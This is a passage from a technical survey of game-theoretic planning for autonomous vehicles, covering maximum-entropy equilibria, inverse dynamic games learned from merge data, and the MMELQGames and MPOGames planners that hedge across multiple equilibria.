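*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates costs from behaviour. The problem has no unique answer, since a cost of zero everywhere would make any route optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity with a principle from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. They described each route by features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average features match those of real drivers. Of the many distributions that do, they chose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed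 to match the data. In that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of minus its cost, the same form as the logit.

They tested it on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 percent for the fastest route.

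They also gave an example that is relevant to how the game equilibrium is defined. Suppose three routes have equal cost, and two of them begin on the same road. The maximum-entropy distribution gives each route a probability of 1/3. A model that chooses each turn by the cost of the best route beyond it gives the shared road a probability of 1/2, so the two routes that begin there get only 1/4 each.

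Taxi drivers choose among roads that do not react to their choices, but in a merge each driver's cost depends on what the other driver does. The two drivers' strategies must therefore form a fixed point, as in quantal response equilibrium.

### The definition

Instead of a single control, each driver now has a *policy* $\pi_t^i(u^i \mid x)$, a probability distribution over controls in state $x$. To evaluate a control $u^1$, the ego vehicle averages over what the other driver might do:

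$$\bar Q_t^1(x,u^1) = \mathbb{E}_{u^2\sim\pi_t^2}\left[\,l^1(x,u^1,u^2) + V_{t+1}^1\big(f(x,u^1,u^2)\big)\right].$$

This is the expected cost-to-go: the cost of the present step plus the value of the state that follows. The policies form an entropic cost equilibrium if, at every step and in every state,

$$\pi_t^1(u^1\mid x) = \frac{e^{-\bar Q_t^1(x,u^1)/\alpha}}{Z_t^1(x)}, \qquad Z_t^1(x) = \int e^{-\bar Q_t^1(x,u)/\alpha}\,du,$$

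and likewise for the other driver. Physicists call this form a Gibbs distribution. The integral $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The two drivers draw their controls independently. Each knows how the other tends to behave in a given state, but not what the other will do at that moment.

Mehr and colleagues set the temperature to 1 for simplicity and write it as $\gamma$ when they discuss other values. *MPOGames*, by So and colleagues, uses the inverse temperature, $\beta = 1/\alpha$.

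### Why it is a Nash equilibrium of another game

The central theorem connects this definition to an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Change the game so that each driver receives a bonus for unpredictability, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi^i(x_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(l^i(x_t,u_t^1,u_t^2) - \alpha H[\pi_t^i(\cdot\mid x_t)]\Big)\right], \qquad H[\pi] = -\int \pi(u)\log\pi(u)\,du.$$

$H$ is the entropy. The entropic cost equilibria of the original game are exactly the Nash equilibria of this new one. The entropy bonus is a mathematical device that produces the right amount of noise, and it doesn't require assuming that drivers enjoy being unpredictable.

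The proof works backwards from the last decision. Hold the other driver's policy fixed. The ego vehicle's problem at step $t$ is then the entropy-regularised *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state by the best choice available there:

$$V_t^1(x) = \min_{\pi}\int \pi(u)\left[\bar Q_t^1(x,u) + \alpha\log\pi(u)\right]du.$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the Gibbs policy. Taking its logarithm and rearranging gives $\bar Q_t^1 = -\alpha\log\pi^* - \alpha\log Z_t^1$. Substituting this into the integral turns the quantity to minimise into

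$$\alpha\int\pi(u)\log\frac{\pi(u)}{\pi^*(u)}\,du \;-\; \alpha\log Z_t^1(x).$$

The first term is $\alpha$ times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The Gibbs policy is therefore the unique best response, and the value of the state is

$$V_t^1(x) = -\alpha\log Z_t^1(x).$$

This value enters $\bar Q$ at the previous step, and the argument repeats back to the first step. If each driver's policy is a best response in this sense, the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the bonus. The converse follows from the same steps in reverse.

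Both versions of the paper give the value as plus the logarithm of the integral, but the sign should be minus. If every cost rises by 5, the value should also rise by 5. $Z$ is multiplied by $e^{-5/\alpha}$, so with a plus sign the value would fall, and drivers at earlier steps would seek out high-cost states. The error does not affect the algorithm, because its derivation starts from the minimisation and not from this formula.

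More importantly, the paper's written definition counts only ordinary costs at later steps, while its proof also includes the later entropy bonuses, which the theorem requires. In the taxi example, if each route costs $c$, the road that leads to two routes has a value of $c - \alpha\log 2$ with the bonus, so its probability is two thirds and each route's is one third. Without later bonuses, the road's probability is one half, which is the distortion that Ziebart and colleagues wanted to avoid.

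As $\alpha$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the lowest-cost action and the policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, every available action becomes equally likely, regardless of cost. Real drivers must lie between these extremes, and each driver can have a different temperature $\alpha$.

### The Gaussian solution

The integral is hard to compute in general, but easy if the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. Then $\bar Q$ is quadratic in the driver's own control, and the exponential of minus a quadratic is a bell curve. In the notation of iLQGames, each driver's policy is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t^i$ and covariance $\Sigma_t^i$:

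$$\mu_t^i = \hat u_t^i - K_t^i\,\delta x_t - k_t^i, \qquad \Sigma_t^i = \alpha\left(R_t^{ii} + B_t^{i\top}S_{t+1}^iB_t^i\right)^{-1}.$$

The mean is the solution for perfectly rational drivers, with the same $K$ and $k$. The matrix in brackets is the curvature of the driver's cost-to-go, which measures how quickly the cost rises as the control moves away from its best value. The driver's choices vary less when small errors raise the cost more.

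A one-step merge shows how this works. Suppose the ego vehicle is 6 metres ahead and both drivers would like the lead to be 10. The ego vehicle can gain $u^1$ metres in the next step and the other car $u^2$ metres, so they miss the target by $u^1 - u^2 - 4$. Let the costs be

$$J^1 = \tfrac12(u^1)^2 + \tfrac12(u^1-u^2-4)^2, \qquad J^2 = \tfrac12(u^2)^2 + (u^1-u^2-4)^2.$$

The other driver cares twice as much about the gap. Setting each driver's derivative to zero gives $2u^1 = 4 + u^2$ and $3u^2 = 2u^1 - 8$. The ego vehicle therefore gains 1 metre, the other car drops back 2 metres, and the lead becomes 9 metres.

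If noise makes the other driver's control vary around $-2$ with variance $\sigma^2$, the ego vehicle's expected cost rises by $\sigma^2/2$ whatever control it chooses. This constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The second derivative of $J^1$ is 2, so the ego vehicle's policy is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance $\alpha/2$. The other driver's policy has mean $-2$ and variance $\alpha/3$. At $\alpha = 1$ the standard deviations are about 0.71 and 0.58 metres, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ they are a tenth as large.

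In a longer game, the ego vehicle's value for a lead of $x$ metres at this step would be $(10-x)^2/16$ plus a constant that depends only on the temperature, so the noise would not change the mean of any earlier decision either. For the same reason, including the later entropy bonuses makes no difference in linear-quadratic games.

This means the equilibrium takes little computation. But the linear-quadratic solution plans the same gap however noisy the other driver is, because a quadratic penalty is the same for an error towards the other car as for an equal error away from it. A careful driver would leave more room beside an erratic one. The temperature changes the probability the model assigns to an unexpected action, which is useful for inferring intentions, but it does not make the plan more cautious.

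### From linear-quadratic games to driving

For real vehicle dynamics, Mehr and colleagues use the same cycle as iLQGames, simulating the average controls forward each time. They begin each update with a full step and halve it until the new trajectory is close enough to the old one. Once the trajectory settles, they draw controls from the bell curves around it.

*Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (So, Stachowicz and Theodorou, 2022) shows that this requires only two additions to the original solver's backward pass: the covariance and a constant in each value function. The paper holds the curvature fixed within each iteration, so the constant does not vary with the state and the average trajectory is again the one for rational drivers. It also points out that the solution has only one mode, though the true maximum-entropy policy may have several.

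### Learning the drivers' costs

So far the drivers' costs have been given. Mehr and colleagues also address the reverse problem, which they call an *inverse dynamic game*: given recordings of several people interacting, find costs under which their behaviour is an equilibrium. They write each driver's cost as a weighted sum of features, $w^i \cdot \phi^i$, where the features might be distance from the goal, closeness to other cars and effort. The method adapts the feature matching of Ziebart and colleagues:

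$$w^i \leftarrow w^i - \gamma\left(\bar\phi^i_{\text{recorded}} - \mathbb{E}_w[\phi^i]\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a learning rate. If the simulated cars come closer together than the real ones did, the average closeness penalty is higher in the simulation, and the update raises the weight on that penalty. The program estimates the simulated average by solving for an equilibrium under the current weights and sampling trajectories from it. It updates one driver's weights, recomputes the equilibrium, and moves on to the next driver.

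For a single driver on a fixed road network, this rule is guaranteed to converge steadily to the weights that make the recordings most probable. The guarantee does not extend to games, because changing one driver's weights also changes how the other drivers behave in equilibrium. In the journal version, Mehr and colleagues varied the order of updates and the starting weights and got the same result each time. This is encouraging, but it covers only their test case.

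Mehr and colleagues first tried the method on simulated agents crossing an open space, with 200 example trajectories generated from known costs. The baseline, continuous inverse optimal control (CIOC), learned each agent's costs separately and treated the others as moving obstacles. They tested whether the learned costs reproduced the right distribution of each feature from new starting positions. With two agents, the game-based method was closer in all 12 comparisons, with divergences of 0.02 to 0.13, compared with 0.07 to 1.90 for CIOC. With three agents, it was closer in 15 of 18, and the three exceptions all concerned control effort. CIOC also produced two-agent trajectories that ended too near their goals in every case.

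These results show that the method can recover costs when the agents actually play an entropic cost equilibrium, since the same solver generated the examples. Learning was also slow, taking about 2 hours with two agents and 26 hours with three on a laptop, although solving the game took 10 and 63 milliseconds per iteration.

### Recorded merges

Mehr and colleagues ran a harder test on the INTERACTION dataset, which contains recorded traffic from several countries. They selected 87 merges on one highway ramp in China, each lasting 5 to 9 seconds. They modelled the merging car and the car behind it as players, treated the car ahead as an obstacle, and learned weights for nine features covering progress, comfort and safety. Then they ran ten simulations from the start of each merge.

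Besides CIOC, they compared the game with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. They fitted the formula's parameters to the same data.

Recorded merges and simulations from the same starting positions (averages)

| Measure | Recorded | Entropic cost equilibrium | Intelligent Driver Model | CIOC |
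|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Speed of following car (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Distance, merging car to leader (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
| Distance, merging car to follower (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 6.84 | 7.01 |

Over five seconds, the game predicted positions better than CIOC and about as well as the Intelligent Driver Model. It had the smallest errors of the three on both speeds and the largest on both distances. The largest error was in the gap between the two players, which it overestimated by 1.27 metres, while the other two methods underestimated it by 0.60 and 0.44 metres. Mehr and colleagues attribute the weaker distance results to greater uncertainty in that measure. But the two drivers negotiate this gap, so a game should help most in predicting it.

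The game matched the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that is a strong benchmark for car following, using costs that could in principle apply to other manoeuvres. However, the formula did just as well without including negotiation. The cars averaged about 11 kilometres per hour in dense traffic, where following the car ahead may explain most of what drivers do.

The journal version adds a method that infers costs from open-loop equilibria. This method recovered the simulated agents' costs less accurately, and on the recorded merges it overfitted the training data and produced jagged, unrealistic paths.

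### Calibration and learned costs in 2026

Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, provide a larger test of whether modelling strategic interaction improves predictions. They calibrated a game with no entropy term on 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C., and compared it with a maximum-entropy model that holds other vehicles' predicted trajectories fixed. In cross-validation, the game's position error was 0.93 metres lower. Its advantage was only 0.33 metres over a version with the same cost functions in which each vehicle planned independently, so strategic interaction improved the predictions by much less than the first comparison suggests. The margin of Mehr and colleagues' game over CIOC in the merge tests may also overstate the benefit of strategic interaction,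 since CIOC differs from their game in more than its treatment of other drivers.

Their data also could not determine how much weight drivers place on avoiding conflicts. This is a problem for any planner that learns its cost function from ordinary traffic, because close calls are rare and the weight matters most when one occurs. In simulations of conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, 43 percent ended in a collision. Khakpour and colleagues reduced this rate by setting the conflict and steering weights from safety and comfort targets and increasing the penalty for contact.

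Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, change both halves of the method of Mehr and colleagues. In place of one fixed set of weights for each driver, a neural network estimates the weights from the last second of motion and, where available, a map. In the game itself, they replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and let the strength of the penalty vary with the situation:

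$$\lambda^i(x) = \lambda_{\min} + (\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or other agent, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly $\lambda$ falls as that distance grows. With their settings, $\lambda$ rises from about 0.5 in open space to 5 at very close range, so drivers keep closer to the reference where a mistake would be most dangerous. Unlike the temperature in the linear-quadratic entropy game, $\lambda$ changes the average plan as well as its spread.

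In 50 simulated ramp merges with five vehicles, the full method had no collisions. It had one with a fixed $\lambda$ and two without the neural network, while a planner that predicted constant speeds before planning had six. The first three results are too close to rank those versions of the method. In a test with two small robots and one person, planning took 35 milliseconds per step on average, fast enough for ten updates a second. But the expert demonstrations in the driving tests came from simulation, and Liu and colleagues list the lack of naturalistic data such as INTERACTION as a limitation.

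## Tracking several equilibria at once in a simulated race

The Gaussian policies of Mehr and colleagues describe drivers who vary around a single plan. In a merge, such a policy can represent a driver who yields a little early or late, but not one who might just as well go first. Stachowicz and Theodorou addressed this in 2022 with a planner called MMELQGames (Multimodal Maximum-Entropy Linear Quadratic Games). It computes several equilibria, keeps a belief over them, and chooses one action that accounts for all of them. Their main test was a simulated race in which a slower car tries to stay ahead of a faster one that can pass on either side.

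### Noise around one trajectory

Mehr and colleagues sampled trajectories of agents crossing an open space and reported that the random policy produced different modes of interaction. Stachowicz and Theodorou disputed this. When they sampled from the one-equilibrium solution in a similar scene, the trajectories formed a tube around the average path.

The algorithm makes this almost inevitable because it approximates the costs and dynamics near one trajectory, centres its bell-curve noise on that trajectory, and uses the feedback matrix $K$ to steer each sample back towards it. More noise widens the spread of samples without creating a second manoeuvre. Suppose the trajectory has two people passing on the left with 1.5 metres between their centres, and they collide if the sideways distance falls below 1 metre. If that distance has a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, about 2 percent of samples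 are collisions and practically none pass on the right. With a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, 5 percent pass on the right, but 32 percent collide.

The narrow tube is also a problem for a planner that infers intentions. If the other person meant to pass on the right at the same distance, their path would be an error of twelve standard deviations under the model, even though passing on the right is a good plan.

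### Why the full problem is too large

In the exact maximum-entropy equilibrium, a policy can have several peaks, one for each manoeuvre. Computing it directly means averaging each agent's cost over every combination of manoeuvres. With $N$ agents, $A$ modes for each agent and $T$ time steps, this takes on the order of

$$T \times A^N$$

evaluations of the costs and dynamics. Over 60 steps, two cars with two modes each need only 240. Five cars with three modes each need 14,580, and ten such cars need more than 3.5 million. The solver has to repeat all of this at every iteration.

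This count is therefore no obstacle for a two-car merge. *MPOGames*, a later paper by So and colleagues, describes a more serious one. If each step's policy is a mixture of bell curves, the number of curves grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Two options at each step give 1,024 combinations after 10 steps and more than $10^{18}$ after 60.

MMELQGames avoids this growth by treating the mode as fixed for the whole plan, so it has to solve only one ordinary game for each equilibrium. That is manageable for two cars, but the number of equilibria can rise quickly as agents are added. In the three-agent scene of Peters and colleagues, every crossing order was an equilibrium. If the same is true for five agents, there are at least 120 equilibria.

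### Who knows which equilibrium

The equilibria alone do not determine how the other driver will behave towards an ego vehicle that is unsure of that driver's intentions. Suppose the other driver means to go first and knows that the ego vehicle is unsure. That driver might benefit from accelerating harder than usual to make the intention clear. The ego vehicle would then have to allow for exaggerated signals, the other driver would have to allow for that, and so on indefinitely.

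To stop this regress, So, Stachowicz and Theodorou assume that the other drivers know the mode and wrongly believe that the ego vehicle knows it too. The ego vehicle is aware of their mistake. With two modes, there are four possible situations.

What each driver believes in a merge with two modes

| Mode | Is the ego vehicle sure of the mode? | What the ego vehicle believes | What the other driver believes |
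|---|---|---|---|
| Ego goes first | Yes | Ego goes first | Ego goes first, and ego knows it |
| Other goes first | Yes | Other goes first | Other goes first, and ego knows it |
| Ego goes first | No | Either, with probabilities $b$ | Ego goes first, and ego knows it |
| Other goes first | No | Either, with probabilities $b$ | Other goes first, and ego knows it |

A driver who means to go first holds the same beliefs, and so behaves the same way, whether or not the ego vehicle is sure of that intention. The solver has already computed this behaviour as the driver's part of the ordinary equilibrium "other goes first". The same holds for a driver who means to yield. The ego vehicle therefore knows how the other driver would act in each mode, up to the usual noise, and is uncertain only about which mode applies.

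Game theorists call this a *game with incomplete information*, and its solution is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each agent minimises its expected cost under its own beliefs. Write $\pi^{2,z}$ for the other driver's policy in mode $z$. Since these policies do not depend on what the ego vehicle decides to do about its uncertainty, finding the Bayesian equilibrium reduces to a decision problem for the ego vehicle alone. The mode is the hidden part of the state and the other driver's controls are the observations, which makes the problem a POMDP. Leaving out the entropy bonus, its value function is

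$$V_t^1(x,b) = \min_{\pi^1}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim b}\ \mathbb{E}_{u^1\sim\pi^1,\,u^2\sim\pi^{2,z}}\left[\,l^1(x,u^1,u^2) + V_{t+1}^1(x',b')\right],$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $b'$ the belief after the ego vehicle has seen $u^2$.

The assumption suits a driver who has decided and thinks the decision is obvious, but many drivers at a merge are still undecided. Peters and colleagues made a similar simplification by assuming that the people in a scene had already agreed on an equilibrium. In both methods, the ego vehicle can find out who will go first but has no part in deciding it.

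### Finding the equilibria

MMELQGames searches again at every planning step, whereas the particle filter draws its starting strategies only once. MMELQGames runs one search per processor core in parallel, each starting from a random policy or, after the first step, from the previous solution shifted forward by one time step.

Each search follows the cycle of iLQGames but replaces its small fixed step with an adaptive one. MMELQGames computes how steeply each driver's cost changes with that driver's own controls, then uses a step that reduces the largest of these slopes. At an equilibrium without active constraints, all the slopes are zero.

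When a search converges, the program saves the equilibrium and restarts that search from controls sampled from its current policy. The noise that represents human error also generates new starting guesses. After a fixed number of iterations, the program groups the saved solutions with k-means, a standard clustering method, and keeps one from each group. K-means requires the number of groups in advance, which is awkward when the search is meant to discover how many modes exist.

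The planner treats track boundaries and minimum separations as constraints, much as ALGAMES does. These constraints apply only to the average controls, so a randomly sampled trajectory can still violate them. Stachowicz and Theodorou therefore suggested limiting the probability of a violation as future work.

They also proved that a converged solution is a local equilibrium if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that each driver's cost curves upwards around it in every permitted direction. The search checks only slopes and constraint violations, and a slope can also be zero at a point where a driver could do better by moving away. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) presents a newer solver that includes the missing curvature check. The solver planned for four miniature race cars, looking 20 steps ahead and usually computing a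 plan in under 130 milliseconds. It returns one local equilibrium at a time, so a planner that needs several would still have to search for them.

### Updating the belief

Before the ego vehicle has observed anything, it needs a starting belief, or *prior*. So, Stachowicz and Theodorou offer two. One favours modes with a low total cost for all $N$ agents, and the other favours modes with a low cost for the ego vehicle:

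$$p_{\text{all}}(z) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V^{i,z}(x_0)\Big), \qquad p_{\text{ego}}(z) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}V^{1,z}(x_0)\Big).$$

Both come from the same trade-off as the drivers' policies, between a low expected cost and a high entropy.

In the worked merge example, whoever goes first has a penalty of 0 and the other has a penalty of 1. The total is the same for both orders, so $p_{\text{all}}$ gives each a probability of one half. $p_{\text{ego}}$ gives "ego goes first" a probability of 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$ and more than 0.9999 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The ego vehicle should go as soon as it is more than 85 percent sure that the other driver will yield. With $p_{\text{ego}}$ and a low temperature, it would go before seeing the other driver do anything.

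Stachowicz and Theodorou recommended $p_{\text{ego}}$ for planning because $p_{\text{all}}$ may favour equilibria that are bad for the ego vehicle when better ones exist. This would be a good reason if the ego vehicle were choosing the equilibrium, but in their construction the other drivers have already chosen it, and the ego vehicle's preferences are not evidence of what they chose. The later *MPOGames* planner uses $p_{\text{all}}$.

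After $k$ observations, the belief is the prior multiplied by the probability of each observed control:

$$b(z) \propto p(z)\prod_{j=1}^{k}\pi^{2,z}\!\left(u^2_{t-j}\mid x_{t-j}\right).$$

To find these probabilities, the planner solves each game from the state $k$ steps ago, which shows what the other driver would have done in each mode since then. Peters and colleagues used a bell curve of fixed width, which they admitted was somewhat arbitrary, whereas MMELQGames derives the width from the game. In a mode where small errors would greatly worsen the other driver's result, even a slight departure from that mode's policy is strong evidence against the mode.

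The formula requires the other driver's accelerations and steering, which So, Stachowicz and Theodorou assume the ego vehicle can observe without error. A real car can measure only the other car's motion. In *MPOGames*, So and colleagues estimate these controls from two successive states.

The planner uses only the last $k$ controls because the other driver may change their mind. Suppose a following car can pass on the left or the right. The left mode predicts a steering input of +1 and the right mode −1, each with a variance of 1. An input $u$ then multiplies the odds of left against right by $e^{2u}$. If the follower steers at +0.5 for ten steps, the odds reach about 22,000 to 1. If it then steers at −0.5, a planner that uses all past controls needs ten more steps to return to even odds, while one that uses the last four needs only two.

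A short memory limits how confident the planner can become. With four inputs of this size, the odds stop at about 55 to 1, and a single clumsy input has more influence. Peters and colleagues suggested that future work could instead give the other agents some probability of switching equilibria at each step. They expected people to switch more often when staying with the current equilibrium would put them at a large disadvantage, which a fixed memory does not take into account.

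### One action for several modes

A method for solving POMDPs of this kind already existed, but So, Stachowicz and Theodorou simplified the problem by assuming that the ego vehicle will learn the true mode after one time step. This is the QMDP approximation that Peters and colleagues had hoped to try. Only the ego vehicle's present action has to account for all the modes, because from the next step on its value function is the one for the true mode, $V^{1,z}$, which the solver already has.

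This action has a simple formula. Suppose the ego vehicle has one control. In mode $z$ its cost-to-go is quadratic, with its lowest point at $u_z$, the control the ego vehicle would choose if it were sure of that mode, and with curvature $q_z$. Averaging over the belief and setting the derivative to zero gives the mean control

$$\bar u^1 = \frac{\sum_z b(z)\,q_z\,u_z}{\sum_z b(z)\,q_z}.$$

Suppose a car defending its lead would steer at +1 to block a pass on the left and at −1 to block one on the right. If the two sides are equally likely and the curvatures are equal, it holds its line. It steers at +0.5 if a pass on the left has a probability of 0.75, or if the sides are equally likely but the curvature is three times as large when the follower goes left. The car steers closer to the action for the mode that is more likely and for the mode in which errors matter more.

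With quadratic costs, the hedged control is a weighted average of the modes' actions, so the objection that Peters and colleagues raised to averaging trajectories still applies, though less strongly. If the ego vehicle could pass a pedestrian on either side, each mode's quadratic cost describes the area around that mode's path and may barely reflect the pedestrian between the two paths. The average of the two controls can then steer the vehicle straight ahead, toward the pedestrian. The planner recomputes its action at every step, but this helps only if the belief soon shifts toward one side.

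Stachowicz and Theodorou limit the method to situations in which other agents have several plausible manoeuvres but the ego vehicle has a single best response to its uncertainty. Whether a merge qualifies depends on the distance to the merge point. Fifty metres before it, easing off is a reasonable compromise between going and yielding, but at the merge point a car that goes halfway is worse off than one that either goes or yields.

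### A slower car defends its lead

In the collision-avoidance test, where sampling from one equilibrium had produced a single tube of trajectories, MMELQGames found both ways for the two agents to pass each other. The program drew a mode from $p_{\text{all}}$ and revealed it to both agents, so neither was uncertain about the other's intentions. The test therefore evaluated only the search for equilibria and did not use the belief update or the hedged action.

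The race used the whole planner. Each car tried to gain progress $s$ along the track relative to the other, with a small penalty for control effort:

$$\min_{u^i}\ (s^j - s^i) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\tfrac12\,u_t^{i\top}R\,u_t^i.$$

The ego vehicle started in front with a lower top speed, so it could stay there only by blocking. Only the car behind was responsible for avoiding a collision. The track was wide enough for the follower to pass on either side, and So, Stachowicz and Theodorou tested both. The follower always planned by iterative best response, while the leader used each of three planners in turn, replanning as it drove.

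Outcome for the slower car in front

| Leader's planner | Follower tries one side | Follower tries the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative best response | Overtaken | Overtaken |
| iLQGames | Stays ahead | Overtaken |
| MMELQGames | Stays ahead | Stays ahead |

Iterative best response ignores the leader's influence on the follower, so moving across the track appears to take effort without any benefit. The leader also has no collision constraint while it is in front. Its best plan under this method is therefore to drive ahead at top speed. The result is a local equilibrium that is bad for the leader because it leaves the follower room to pass.

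iLQGames does account for the follower's response to being blocked, and on one side this was enough. On the other side, the solver was still working from its previous solution. Three time steps after the follower had begun to turn, iLQGames continued to predict a pass on the wrong side, and the leader covered that side while the follower went by. MMELQGames had solutions for both sides, and the follower's recent controls shifted its belief to the correct one.

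Later work had the same difficulty with starting guesses. *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026), which tested a solver on miniature race cars, says that starting from the previous solution is highly prone to poor local optima in tightly constrained games with several agents. Racing planners still often compute only one local equilibrium. The drone planner in *Strategizing at Speed* (2026), for example, solves for the opponent's trajectory and its own best response together, but searches only for a local solution.

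The experiment by So, Stachowicz and Theodorou clearly shows how a planner can fail by following one equilibrium, but it is small, with one race shown per side for each planner. They reported no computing times and no success rates over varied starting positions. They also did not test a maximum-likelihood planner, which would track both equilibria and act on the likelier one. A leader using that planner might have blocked both passes too. The result therefore supports tracking several equilibria but leaves open whether hedging between them adds anything.

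The follower did not play the equilibrium policies that the leader's belief update assumes, which makes the correct inference more impressive, but it was an easy opponent in that it never tried to mislead the leader. A human racer might feint to the left and pass on the right. In the game that MMELQGames solves, a feint would be pointless because the follower believes that the leader already knows which side it will take. The planner would therefore treat a feint as evidence of the follower's real intention.

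The race rules also let the leader move into the follower's path without any duty to avoid contact. *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) gives attacker and defender different constraints too, but its rules restrict the defender, and the attacker plans its overtaking around those restrictions. In road traffic both drivers have to avoid a crash, so a merging car has less to gain from blocking and more to lose from misjudging the other driver.

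### Equilibria the search may miss

MMELQGames can assign probability only to equilibria it has found, and its search is not guaranteed to be thorough, as So, Stachowicz and Theodorou acknowledge. If the solver misses an equilibrium, the probabilities of the others still add up to one, so the planner may become confident in the least bad of several wrong explanations. MMELQGames found two equilibria in a three-agent version of the collision-avoidance test, while Peters and colleagues found eight in their three-agent scene. The scenes and cost functions differed, so both counts may be right, but neither method can confirm that it found every equilibrium.

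A systematic search can offer such a guarantee, but it takes more computation. Engle and colleagues compared their nested search, which returns only the equilibrium that a chosen objective ranks best, with an older algorithm by Steven LaValle and Seth Hutchinson that keeps every candidate not clearly worse than another. With two cars and few possible motions, the nested search was at most about twice as fast. On dense graphs with long plans, it was 100 to 1,000 times as fast, largely because the older algorithm kept so many candidates. Tracking every equilibrium thus takes much more computation than finding one, even when the possible motions are limited to a graph.

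A planner could also choose its starting guesses by *homotopy class* instead of relying on chance. Two paths belong to the same class if one can be bent into the other without crossing an obstacle, so passing a car on the left and passing it on the right are in different classes. Starting one search in each class would cover the main options. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) notes that planners based on these classes explore distinct routes well but do not explicitly model how several decision-makers interact, and aims to combine them with games. The classes would not separate all equilibria, however, because agents can pass on the same side in two equilibria but differ in how much room they make for each other.

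The racing system in *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses a neural network to propose a fixed number of alternative trajectories directly from recent motion, such as overtaking on the left, overtaking on the right or braking behind the opponent. It evaluates their likely outcomes before committing to one. But these are candidate plans for one car, and the opponent's behaviour need not be a best response to them.

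For their merge planner, So and colleagues dropped the random search. They gave the solver two starting guesses, one for each order of the cars, and treated the two resulting equilibria as the complete set.

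## MPOGames: hedging by weighing equilibria with a belief

Because the set of equilibria is fixed at two, the merge planner does not have to search for modes and only has to choose an action. MPOGames, which So and colleagues developed at Georgia Tech and the Toyota Research Institute, keeps most of the theory behind MMELQGames. It assumes that the other driver has settled on a mode. The ego vehicle holds a belief over the modes and picks the next control with the lowest expected cost. MPOGames adds an arrangement of these steps that can run on a moving car, and a small game with an exact solution for checking the hedging.

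### The planning loop

The loop starts by solving the merge from each of the two starting guesses. The two drivers share the same penalty for closeness, which makes the game easier to solve. Write $c^i$ for the costs that depend only on driver $i$'s own motion, and $h$ for the shared penalty:

$$J^i = c^i(U^i) + h(U^1,U^2), \qquad P = c^1(U^1) + c^2(U^2) + h(U^1,U^2).$$

If the ego vehicle changes its own controls, $c^2$ stays the same, so $P$ changes by exactly as much as $J^1$. The same holds for the other driver. Any local minimum of $P$ is therefore a local equilibrium, and the solver can treat the game as a single optimisation problem, for which fast software exists. Game theorists call such a game a *potential game*.

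The shortcut requires both drivers to dislike closeness equally, much as the shared multiplier in ALGAMES does. Where that is unrealistic, iLQGames or ALGAMES could solve the game instead. Minimising $P$ compares fixed lists of controls, so strictly speaking it finds an open-loop equilibrium, although So and colleagues describe theirs as a feedback equilibrium. One backward pass of iLQGames along the resulting trajectory then computes the other driver's policy $\pi^{2,z}$ and the ego vehicle's value function $V^{1,z}$ in each mode $z$, which the rest of the loop needs. The planner stores each value function as a quadratic.

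Next, the planner estimates what the other driver has just done. It cannot see the pedals or the steering wheel, so it finds the control that best explains the change between two successive states:

$$\hat u_t^2 = \arg\min_{u}\ \big\lVert x_{t+1} - f(x_t,u_t^1,u)\big\rVert^2.$$

With steps of 0.05 seconds, this estimate is sensitive to measurement error. If speed readings are typically off by 0.05 metres per second, an acceleration computed from two of them is typically off by about 1.4 metres per second squared, as much as gentle braking. The bell curves in the game describe only human error, so the planner could treat a noisy reading as a sign of yielding unless it raises the temperature to cover sensor error too.

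MPOGames then uses the estimated control to update the belief by Bayes' rule. In So and colleagues' formulation, the update is a recursion that multiplies in every observation. It has no cut-off like the one that let MMELQGames discard old evidence when a driver changed their mind.

With the new belief, the planner looks for one control that does well on average:

$$\min_{u^1}\ \sum_z b(z)\left[\,l^{1,z} + V_{t+1}^{1,z}\big(x_{t+1}^z\big)\right],$$

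where $l^{1,z}$ is the cost of the present step and $x_{t+1}^z$ the next state if the other driver follows mode $z$. The full method gives the ego vehicle a noisy policy too, but the car executes only its mean. Randomness is part of the model of other people and has no place in the ego vehicle's own driving. The result goes to a lower-level controller, which tracks the planned motion and corrects for errors in the vehicle model.

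### Running the steps at different speeds

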